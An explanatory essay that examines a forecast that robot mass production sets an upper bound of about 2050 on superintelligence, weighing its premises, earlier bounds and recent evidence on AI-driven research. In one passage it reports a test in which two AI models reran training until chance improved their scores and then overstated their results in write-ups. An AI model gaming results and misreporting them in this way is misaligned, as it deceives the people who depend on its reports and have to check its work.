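# Robot mass production as an upper bound on when superintelligence arrives

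## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including invention. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, in a passage that the research group Forethought quotes in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People who forecast the date of superintelligence usually try to guess when researchers will discover how to build it, but nobody has a good way to date a discovery in advance. The question here is whether we can know a latest date for superintelligence without knowing what people will invent.

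In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), a short essay on the web forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues that robot mass production sets a rough upper bound on when superintelligence arrives. Even if nobody finds a better way to build AI, he thinks present methods will produce AI good enough to run robots, and the robots will build more robots, factories and chips. If robot-run industry doubled about ten times, the world would have a thousand times more computing power, and AI research that would have taken centuries would take months. That research would produce whatever idea was still missing for superintelligence. Nesov estimates that this process would end in about 2050.

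In the title of the Twenty Years post, "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds the next AI, and "takeoff" means the start of runaway progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from general AI to superintelligence. Two decades is slow by that measure. Good's reasoning seems to lead to a much faster takeoff, so Nesov spends most of the argument explaining the delay.

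### Compute, and why fast AI may learn slowly

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running AI. It depends on the number and speed of chips and is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one step of arithmetic. In a companion post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov estimates that the main training run of a leading model takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and will take about 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, roughly 170 times as much. The chips for the 2031 run would draw 10 gigawatts of power, and a thousand times as many chips would draw 10 terawatts. When a reader took him to be reasoning from AI companies' budgets, Nesov cited these figures and replied that no company could buy that many chips in the 2030s, whatever its budget, because the world's industry cannot make them.

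Companies train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which gives it broad but fairly shallow abilities. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, software grades the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever worked. This second stage produces deep skill in a particular kind of work, but someone has to write the tasks and the graders. The model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed once customers are using it. Teaching a further deep skill therefore takes another turn of the training loop, which is one round of finding what a model cannot do, making training material for it, and training the next model.

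Nesov expects AI to take over this whole loop between 2028 and 2032. A system that can find gaps in its own skills, write its own exercises and train its own successor is general in the sense that it can in principle learn any human job. It is slow-learning general AI because it learns only by training a new model, which takes weeks or months. Forethought allows about three months to train a new leading model, but notes that smaller adjustments take much less time.

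The same system reasons very quickly. Nesov estimates that models produce text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed. In a day, a model working on battery chemistry might get through months of a person's reasoning, starting from everything it absorbed in training, and discover something new. It can write the finding down and read it back. On Nesov's account, however, the system cannot master the finding as a practised chemist would, or build the next discovery on it, until the next model has trained on it. He writes in the comments that most important inventions start from what people already understand and take one more step. A clever model may take longer steps than a clever person, but that gives it little advantage if each step does not follow the last much faster than in human science.

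Nesov rejects the obvious ways to speed up the loop other than adding compute. Removing the human engineers would help only a little, since much of the time is spent waiting for the chips to finish. Smaller models would train faster, but he judges that even the leading models of 2026 probably fall just short of being able to learn the skills the loop requires. Specialised chips can make a finished model answer faster, but they don't reduce the FLOP needed to train it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, lends more general support. It finds that self-improvement cannot accelerate towards infinite speed in finite time unless the time each feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

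All this holds only until someone makes a paradigm breakthrough, meaning a new method rather than a refinement of existing ones. Nesov mainly has in mind AI that learns deep skills while it works, by updating itself continuously without damaging the abilities it already has. One reader doubted that the lack of this one ability could hold up progress for a decade or more, with so many people working on the problem. Nesov replied that the problem is already very old, and that another fifteen years without a solution would not be very surprising. The upper bound still holds if he is wrong about that, because an earlier breakthrough would only bring superintelligence sooner.

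### The chronology

Here are the dates in the Twenty Years post, with two intermediate ones that Nesov gives in the comments.

| Stage | Time after the previous stage | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-learning general AI | | 2028–2032 |
| Robots useful for most kinds of work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry matches human industry's capacity to build compute | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Training loop 10 times faster | | 2038–2043 |
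| Training loop 100 times faster | | 2042–2047 |
| Training loop 1,000 times faster | | 2044–2050 |

General AI does not bring useful robots at once, because each new engineering problem takes several rounds of the slow training loop. Once robots can do most jobs, demand for them becomes enormous and the conversion period begins. These are the years in which existing human-run industry retools to make robots in large numbers. Nesov estimates the length of this period from the compute buildout, the rapid construction of AI chips, data centres and their power supply since 2022. The buildout took five or six years to reshape industry after ChatGPT showed there was a market. He bases the scale of robot production on carmaking, which has revenues of two to three trillion dollars a year. He argues that robots produced on that scale would do a significant share of the work humans now do, so growth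 could continue past the point where human industry runs out of workers and factories.

The next stage is the industrial explosion, fast compounding growth of physical production once robots can build robots and factories without human labour. Nesov supposes a doubling time of about one year, so ten years would multiply capacity by about 1,000 (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The slow ends of his ranges add up to his stated date of 2050 (2032 + 3 + 5 + 10), while the fast ends give 2043, a year before his stated date of 2044. The intermediate dates fit less well. Going from 100 times to 1,000 times takes more than three doublings, but he allows only two or three years for it. These are rounded estimates in a forum post, so a difference of a year or two matters little.

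A thousandfold speed-up would cut a two-month training loop to about an hour and a half, if training time shrinks in proportion to the added chips. A century of research at the old pace would take five weeks. At that speed, even slow-learning AI should find the missing method, which should then set off a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning runaway AI progress from better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. The robots therefore lead to superintelligence indirectly, by making enough compute for an inefficient kind of AI to invent an efficient one.

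Forethought describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up AI progress: better software, better chip designs, and more chip factories. It expects the factory loop to come last and respond most slowly, since a new chip plant takes years to build. Nesov bases his date on this slowest loop and assumes no help from the software loop before the factories have produced the chips.

### The premises

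Nesov does not number his premises. Written out separately, there are seven.

1. General AI arrives without a paradigm breakthrough. Larger models and an automated training loop are enough, and they are in place by 2032 at the latest.

2. Compute growth then slows. Transistors no longer shrink much, so more compute means more chips, and leading chips need EUV machines, the extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Nesov's earlier post *Slowdown After 2028* had training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If this premise is false, the date moves closer. Its job is to explain why the wait could last until 2050 at all.

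3. Such AI makes robots useful, and industry converts to making them. Robots must become cheap and capable enough for investors to rebuild supply chains around them within a few years.

4. Robot-run industry doubles about once a year, and keeps it up for ten years. The Twenty Years post introduces this with an "if" and offers no calculation for it. It is also the premise on which the date leans hardest: with a doubling time of two years, the same ten doublings take until 2054–2059.

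5. That growth can be turned into compute. A thousand times more steel and motors is no use here unless the chips, the machines that make the chips, and the electricity grow with them.

6. A thousand times more compute brings the missing breakthrough. There has to be a better method to find, and faster training loops have to be a way of finding it.

7. Nobody stops it. Nesov excludes a ban, a pause or another disruption. One reader who found the reasoning sound added the same condition in more concrete terms: regulators must let the robots multiply, on Earth or in space, and no world war may intervene.

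If any premise other than the second fails, the date moves later or the argument no longer gives one. Nesov supports the second premise with detailed estimates of chips and model sizes and the third with an analogy to two industries, but he offers very little support for the fourth.

### The author's own odds

Several readers read the Twenty Years post as predicting that superintelligence will arrive around 2050, and some found that far too late. One wrote that models had been improving so fast that 2030 looked like the latest plausible date. Nesov replied in the comments that he would give 50% for takeoff by 2032, before the industrial explosion begins. He bases this on the growth in compute still to come before the slowdown, which may unlock abilities that smaller models cannot reach, and on the chance that the models of 2028–2032 will make fairly easy discoveries that people have missed.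 He adds that existing compute already looks sufficient for a breakthrough to lead to very large advances.

The 2050 date applies to the other half of Nesov's odds, the worlds in which none of this happens. It is an upper bound, meaning a date by which something will have become possible under stated conditions. A reader told Nesov that he should have made this clearer. He agreed, saying that he had stated it at the beginning and the end but that it probably needed to be part of the framing.

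Another reader objected that if nothing fundamentally new appeared in AI until the 2040s, it would be the longest drought in major technical advances since the invention of flight. Nesov answered that he does not think the drought likely, only "not too unlikely", and that the transformer, the network design behind present language models, in some sense took more than sixty years to invent. That precedent is weaker than it sounds because, as a reader replied, no early computer could have run a transformer large enough to be useful, so the idea had little value until the hardware existed. But the reply also lends some support to the sixth premise, since if good ideas depend on hardware, a thousand times more hardware ought to make some of them usable.

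Much earlier forecasts are therefore compatible with the bound. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks automated AI research will produce a great deal of progress in a single year. He counts AI as superintelligent if it is at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than far exceeding them. Patel could be right without making the 2050 bound false, although Nesov's slow scenario would then not have happened.

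Nesov varies in how firmly he states the bound. In the post, he writes that the breakthrough will arrive "probably by 2040-2045, but certainly by 2050". In the comments, he calls the 2050 bound "extremely likely" and rules out a takeoff later than 2060, barring a ban, pause or other disruption.

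## What an upper bound on an arrival date claims

An upper bound on an arrival date claims that the event will happen by that date, so it stays true if the event comes decades earlier. A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If superintelligence had not arrived by 2045, that would count against Nesov's median of 2032 but would be consistent with his bound of 2050.

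A lower bound on an arrival date is the earliest date that something could arrive. For example, if someone argues that superintelligence needs chips no factory can make before 2030, they have given a lower bound of 2030. Their argument doesn't limit how long after 2030 superintelligence could arrive.

An upper bound on an arrival date is a latest date, so it requires a reason to think growth will reach at least some minimum speed. It is easy to confuse with an upper bound on speed, which gives an earliest date. In discussions of how fast robots could multiply, people sometimes use "upper bound" in this second sense, for the fastest growth that physics might allow, with nanotechnology as the extreme case. An argument that robots could conceivably copy themselves in five weeks therefore does little to support Nesov's bound. He needs evidence that doubling won't take much more than a year.

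### Why one slow route is enough

Superintelligence might come from a clever idea next year, from AI research on the chips we already have, or from mass-produced robots. It arrives by whichever route is quickest. Suppose the robot route has a 90% chance of producing it by 2050. Then the overall chance by 2050 is at least 90%, because the other routes can only add to it. In symbols, if Tₖ is the arrival time by route k and T is the smallest of these times, then P(T ≤ t) ≥ P(Tₖ ≤ t) for every k. A forecaster can therefore put an upper bound on the date without estimating when the other routes would succeed.

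The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used similar reasoning against an earlier forecast that centred on the 2050s, as Scott Alexander recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Yudkowsky argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first, so the forecast was too late either way.

The reasoning assumes that trying the fast routes leaves the slow one open. A frightening accident with software could lead to a ban that also stops the robots, or a run of disappointing models could scare off the people who would have paid for the factories. The reasoning is also stronger if the routes don't share a weak point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, has different bottlenecks from machine learning and so need not stall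 when machine learning does. The robot route is less independent because it begins with general AI built by present methods. If those methods stall before 2032, both the fast routes and the slow one would be set back.

### Possible by a date, or built by it

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov calls 2050 a bound on the "feasibility" of superintelligence, which is a weaker claim than that someone will have built it by then. For example, Max Schons (2026) argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that recent advances have opened a path to mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That map doesn't exist yet, and it won't until someone pays for the work and does it.

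In the robot argument, though, only the last step, building superintelligence, can be merely possible. The robots, power plants and chip factories all have to exist, because the research can't be done without enough compute. So even the weaker claim that superintelligence will be feasible requires governments and investors to let a very large industry grow. Once that industry exists, superintelligence should be built soon after it becomes possible, and Nesov's outer limit of 2060 applies to takeoff itself.

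### The formula

Nesov's chronology amounts to a sum:

latest date = arrival of general AI + years until robots are useful + conversion period + doubling time × log₂(growth needed)

The logarithm is the number of doublings, about ten for thousandfold growth. Using Nesov's one-year doubling time and the late end of each range gives 2032 + 3 + 5 + (1 × 10) = 2050.

The first three terms behave simply. If general AI comes in 2037 instead of 2032, the bound moves from 2050 to 2055, and each further year of delay moves it by another year. The doubling time counts ten times over. At two years per doubling the sum is 2032 + 3 + 5 + (2 × 10) = 2060. (The 2059 given earlier for the same case starts from Nesov's own date for the end of conversion, which is a year before the sum of his late ends.)

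The bound is much less sensitive to how much growth superintelligence requires than to the doubling time. If the world needed ten thousand times as much compute instead of a thousand times, that would take about 3.3 more doublings, or a little over three years at Nesov's pace. If each doubling took six months longer, a thousandfold increase would take five years longer.

Adding the stages end to end is cautious, since they might overlap in practice. One reader of the post expected investors to start mass-producing robots before the robots were profitable, as they have done with data centres, and would have put that milestone a few years earlier.

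### Whole brain emulation

People have tried to bound the date before. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, examined a plan to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. This would give human-level AI that people could copy, rather than superintelligence. The plan was appealing because nobody would have to understand intelligence first. A complete record of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part changes, might be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation had a well-defined goal and that nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

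They then asked when a computer costing $1 million would be fast enough. The answer depends on how much biological detail the model needs and on which price trend continues.

| Detail in the model | FLOP per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple spiking units | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
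| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

These are lower bounds. The hardware would cost too much before the year given, and the calculation doesn't show that the rest of the work would be finished by then. Sandberg and Bostrom also concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrical level of detail is enough. This sounds like an upper bound, but it follows only if computing power is the last thing to be ready.

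It now looks as though computing power will be ready before the biological data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons points out that they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron five to ten times too few connections. The field lacks biological data. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that the cost of mapping a neuron's connections had fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Recording what the neurons do has gone less well. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and even in the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, the best recordings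 cover around half.

Researchers now have several complete wiring maps of the fruit fly, and in September 2026 a new one set off a craze for videos of simulated flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked into how the demos worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the best-known demo said that it had learned a single song and made little use of what the fly saw. Even realistic behaviour is weak evidence of an accurate copy. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained a network to translate between them, and the fly walked very realistically.

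The hardest part may be finding the rules by which a brain changes as it learns. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, most models so far keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can react for a short while but can't learn or form memories. To find the rules, someone would need to watch individual connections change over hours or days, but the methods that can resolve them also destroy the tissue. This leaves emulation with much the same limitation as Nesov's slow-learning AI, which also can't learn deeply while it runs.

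Schons puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s if things go well, and says it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. So "before mid-century" is now the optimistic end of the range, and the latest date from this route is near the end of the century. Some of the delay comes from a lack of funding rather than from biology. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

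### The evolution anchor

The second argument starts from the fact that evolution, a blind process, has already produced human intelligence. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect something like raising world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. It compares the task with six quantities taken from biology. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the calculation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons. Multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²¹ animals alive at any time and 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal, about as much as a tiny worm does, gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

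If researchers could do no better than imitate natural selection, they would need roughly that much compute. Cotra expected them to do better, because nothing pushed evolution to minimize the computation it used. She noted that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained with less compute than evolution used in a second, and was already far more capable than the first animals with neurons. She put about 90% probability on the evolution anchor's amount of compute, or less, being enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods. For the other 10%, which she thought someone could reasonably raise to 25%, she assumed no transformative AI this century.

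*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* explicitly recasts the argument as a latest date. It assumes that compute is the main bottleneck and that AI companies are not much worse than nature at turning compute into intelligence. On these assumptions, human-level AI becomes possible, at the latest, when companies can afford as much compute as nature used. The post's estimates of that amount run from 10³¹ FLOP for a short, accelerated evolution to 10⁴³ FLOP for the evolution of mammals, a trillionfold range that is wide even for an upper bound.

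Critics found conditions that the number leaves out. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that it counts the animals' neurons but not their environment. Evolution selected animals for how they coped with weather, food and each other, and simulating all that could take many orders of magnitude more compute. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raised a problem that more compute might not solve. A search needs a space of possible designs that contains a good one and can be searched efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a space for general AI. I think Lin's objection is more serious because it could leave us without a bound, while Sempere's makes the bound later.

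The headline forecast in Cotra's report, a median in the 2050s, now looks much too late. Alexander attributes the error mainly to algorithms, which made training about 200% more efficient each year when Cotra had allowed for about 30%. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher, arguing that the compute needed for general AI was the hard part of the estimate and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Both criticisms count against the median but not against the evolution anchor as a latest date, because faster progress than expected only makes arrival earlier. But nobody has tested the anchor, because AI companies found methods that needed less compute and never had to try it.

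The robots would not make 10⁴¹ FLOP attainable. Nesov's projected training run for 2031 uses about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching 10⁴¹ from there would take about 39 doublings, and his argument includes only ten, so his bound still depends on finding a better method.

### What makes such a bound trustworthy

An upper bound is more convincing if people have already done each step, or something close to it. The emulation argument lacked such a precedent for one of its steps, which was to write down learning rules that nobody knew. Most steps in the robot argument have one, since companies have retooled factories before and already make motors and chips in large numbers. The exception is the last step, a discovery that nobody can schedule.

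Hidden conditions are harder to guard against. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a rule from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who wanted anyone proposing an untested technology to list the assumptions no laboratory had checked and experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. The robot argument can meet part of this demand because its stages have dates. If robots are still not useful for most work at the end of 2035, the formula shows how much later the bound must be.

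An upper bound should also use the longest durations that a sensible person would defend. Nesov's three years to make robots useful and five to convert industry are reasonable guesses, but not especially generous ones. Doubling both would move the bound to 2058. A forecaster who is 95% sure of each of the four terms in the sum can guarantee only 80% confidence in the total, because the 5% chances of running over can add up. "Certainly by 2050" would require near-certainty about all four terms, and Nesov gives no upper limit for the doubling time.

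## Whether software progress could stall after general AI arrives

Nesov's 2050 date allows for a stall in software progress, in which AI keeps improving but there are no paradigm breakthroughs, such as a way for AI to learn deep skills while it works. Companies still train bigger models, write new exercises for reinforcement learning and refine their methods, and this ordinary work is enough to reach general AI. The AI of 2040 could then be far more useful than the AI of 2032 but still need weeks of training to master something new.

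The bound still depends on the software assumption that present methods will reach general AI. A delay would only make the bound later, but if those methods never reached general AI, no AI could run the robots and the argument would give no date.

The main reason to think software progress could stall after general AI arrives is that much past progress in algorithms helped only because compute was growing at the same time. If limits on chip supply slow the growth of compute in the 2030s, software progress might slow too. A stall may still seem strange, because it would mean that ordinary research achieved something as hard as general AI and then, with AI doing much of the research, found nothing fundamental for another ten or fifteen years.

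### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Researchers compare two training algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. If the old algorithm reaches some level of performance with compute C and the new one reaches it with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For a scale-independent algorithm, f(C) is constant, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves the compute needed to train a huge one. For a scale-dependent algorithm, the gain changes with the amount of compute.

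Performance here usually means pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss has a floor, and the part above it falls roughly as a power of compute, say C⁻ᵃ with the old algorithm and C⁻ᵇ with the new one. Setting the two losses equal makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing as long as compute budgets do, so a single idea can look like many years of steady progress.

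Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most recent progress in pretraining was of this sort. They trained small language models of two designs, the Transformer and the LSTM, the standard design before it. The largest had 29 million weights, tiny by current standards. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for loss, and only one twenty-sixth to reach a harder one.

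They also undid some of the refinements that researchers have made to the Transformer since 2017. Most saved little compute, and the savings overlapped. Judging by their separate effects, four refinements should together have given a 3.43-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Undoing the refinements hardly changed how quickly loss fell as compute grew, so their benefit doesn't seem to depend on scale.

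Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the 2025 value on a trend line through notable models (the largest training runs used far more). At that scale, the total gain since 2017 is about 21,400-fold. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer accounts for a factor of 846, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text accounts for nearly 10, and everything else combined accounts for less than 3.

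Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares this with a world in which compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the gain over the same years would have been about 155-fold. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the compute people actually used, and would have doubled about every 13 months with compute held fixed. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, without which progress would have been much slower still. Gundlach and colleagues mention an even lower figure for 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 20-fold.

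The large number comes from extrapolating the curves to about a million times more compute than the biggest experiments used, and nobody has trained an LSTM near that size. Gundlach and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on training data. Patel and Han (2026) did so in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, training small models on each year's public data with each year's public model design. They found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had given a gain of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, and better models a gain of 3.7.

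If those two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, again a doubling every 13 months. This time none of the gain comes from the invention of the Transformer, which was already two years old in 2019. Progress at fixed compute has therefore been slower than the headline figures suggest, but well above zero. Patel and Han warn that selecting data carefully probably helps small models more than large ones. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable at all.

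Scale dependence can also make progress appear to continue after researchers stop finding new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to a plain Transformer. If compute growth slowed, progress measured against the LSTM would slow as well, even if researchers were as inventive as before.

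New ideas might also be harder to recognise. The Transformer was a sixfold improvement at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but a better algorithm might show no advantage until someone tried it at great scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which a better algorithm improves AI only if there is enough training compute to use it. In that model, automated researchers could greatly improve algorithms but see little benefit until more chips arrived.

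Readers of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* disagreed about how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. One attributed more than 90% of it to compute growth and concluded that a slowdown in compute would automatically slow everything else. Another replied that this argument long predates language models and is convincing up to a point, but that it is weaker than it looks once you examine the data.

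### Why the same finding can favour an explosion

Forethought thinks scale dependence can support a plausible argument either for or against a software-only intelligence explosion. The argument against, described above, is that if past progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, future progress at fixed compute should be slower too.

One argument for further software progress is that the past may be a poor guide. Suppose each increase in compute makes new ideas useful. Researchers have thoroughly searched for ideas that work on small budgets, but nobody could test the ones that need enormous budgets. The number of good ideas found at 10²⁷ FLOP would then be weak evidence of how many could be found at 10³². An intelligence explosion that began after another large increase in compute might find many algorithms that would have been useless before.

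Scale also makes good ideas easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a very bad Transformer would easily beat the LSTM, because at today's scale it might be 100 times better than the LSTM, while a good one would be 1,000 times better. A researcher, whether human or AI, would therefore need less judgement to spot such an idea.

If growth in compute makes new ideas available, the most should become available in the last years before that growth slows, which is also when AI becomes able to look for them. A stall is therefore least plausible just after general AI arrives, and becomes more plausible if several years of slow compute growth pass without AI finding any new ideas. Forethought considers all this uncertain, partly because nobody has measured how much reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, depends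 on scale.

### AI as an inventor of training methods

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent something new in machine learning (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither of the two models had seen it or could use the internet.

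Sol got 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 got 2%, effectively no improvement. On a more generous reading Sol got 35%, but its technique made training much slower, and even the small gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. In their write-ups, they presented the techniques as new and useful. A person would have to check everything such a system reported, which would remove much of the benefit of automating the work.

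Newer models did better, probably because they had read about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it and stopped after some bad results. So the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

This is one task with a modest budget. Still, the human method improves existing training, which is much less than the breakthrough Nesov has in mind, and models that can't match it are not close to inventing a new kind of learning. That may change, since Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Software progress would stall only if the models of the 2030s were also unable to make such a breakthrough.

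AI already does a good deal of research work when people direct it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In November, OpenAI reported in another post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

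These figures don't measure the choice of research direction, which is the part of research that matters most for a breakthrough. They are better evidence for Nesov's first premise, that ordinary methods will soon automate the training loop, because much of that loop consists of the kind of well-defined tasks they measure.

### Signs that progress is speeding up

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss, on the logarithmic measure OpenAI uses, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI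 Speed Limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

AI may have had little to do with the acceleration so far. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. The steep part of the curve begins around the month that work came out. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but thinks any alternative should have to explain the acceleration better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which he thinks is possible but unlikely.

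Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. AI still improved a great deal in that time. A stall in one kind of training therefore need not stop the others, which gives some support to the claim that ordinary progress can continue until general AI arrives.

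The strongest claim that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. The estimate is rough, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The published report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI.

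Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working for capability to grow twice as fast. A model's capability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so if compute grows at its old rate, efficiency must be growing perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding more efficient algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the efficiency speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff guessed about twelve.

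She adds that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, researchers who work ten times as fast make only twice the progress, because their compute has not grown to match.

Another possible cause of the acceleration is reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, observes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, so perhaps it got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning.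 It found the acceleration in three of four measures, but not in a set of coding tasks unlike those that companies had been training on.

If nostalgebraist is right, each company got one large improvement from one new method, then progressed steadily at the new rate. That fits the pattern of rare jumps that Gundlach and colleagues infer from pretraining. If METR is right, AI is now helping to sustain the faster pace, and it would be odd for that help to stop just as the AI became general. Either way, these data contain no paradigm breakthrough in Nesov's sense, since every model involved still learns by training a successor. Rapid progress with present methods makes it more likely that his countdown will start on time and less likely that it will have to run to the end.

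### Solving problems and inventing methods

AI has been much more impressive in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as OpenAI announced on its *Milestone* page. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported the result in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The main theorem has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

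These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know. Nesov thinks a slow-learning model can take only one step beyond its training, but the solution to a problem that had been open since 1859 suggests that this step can be very long. If the missing learning method is within one such step, slow learning wouldn't delay its discovery much.

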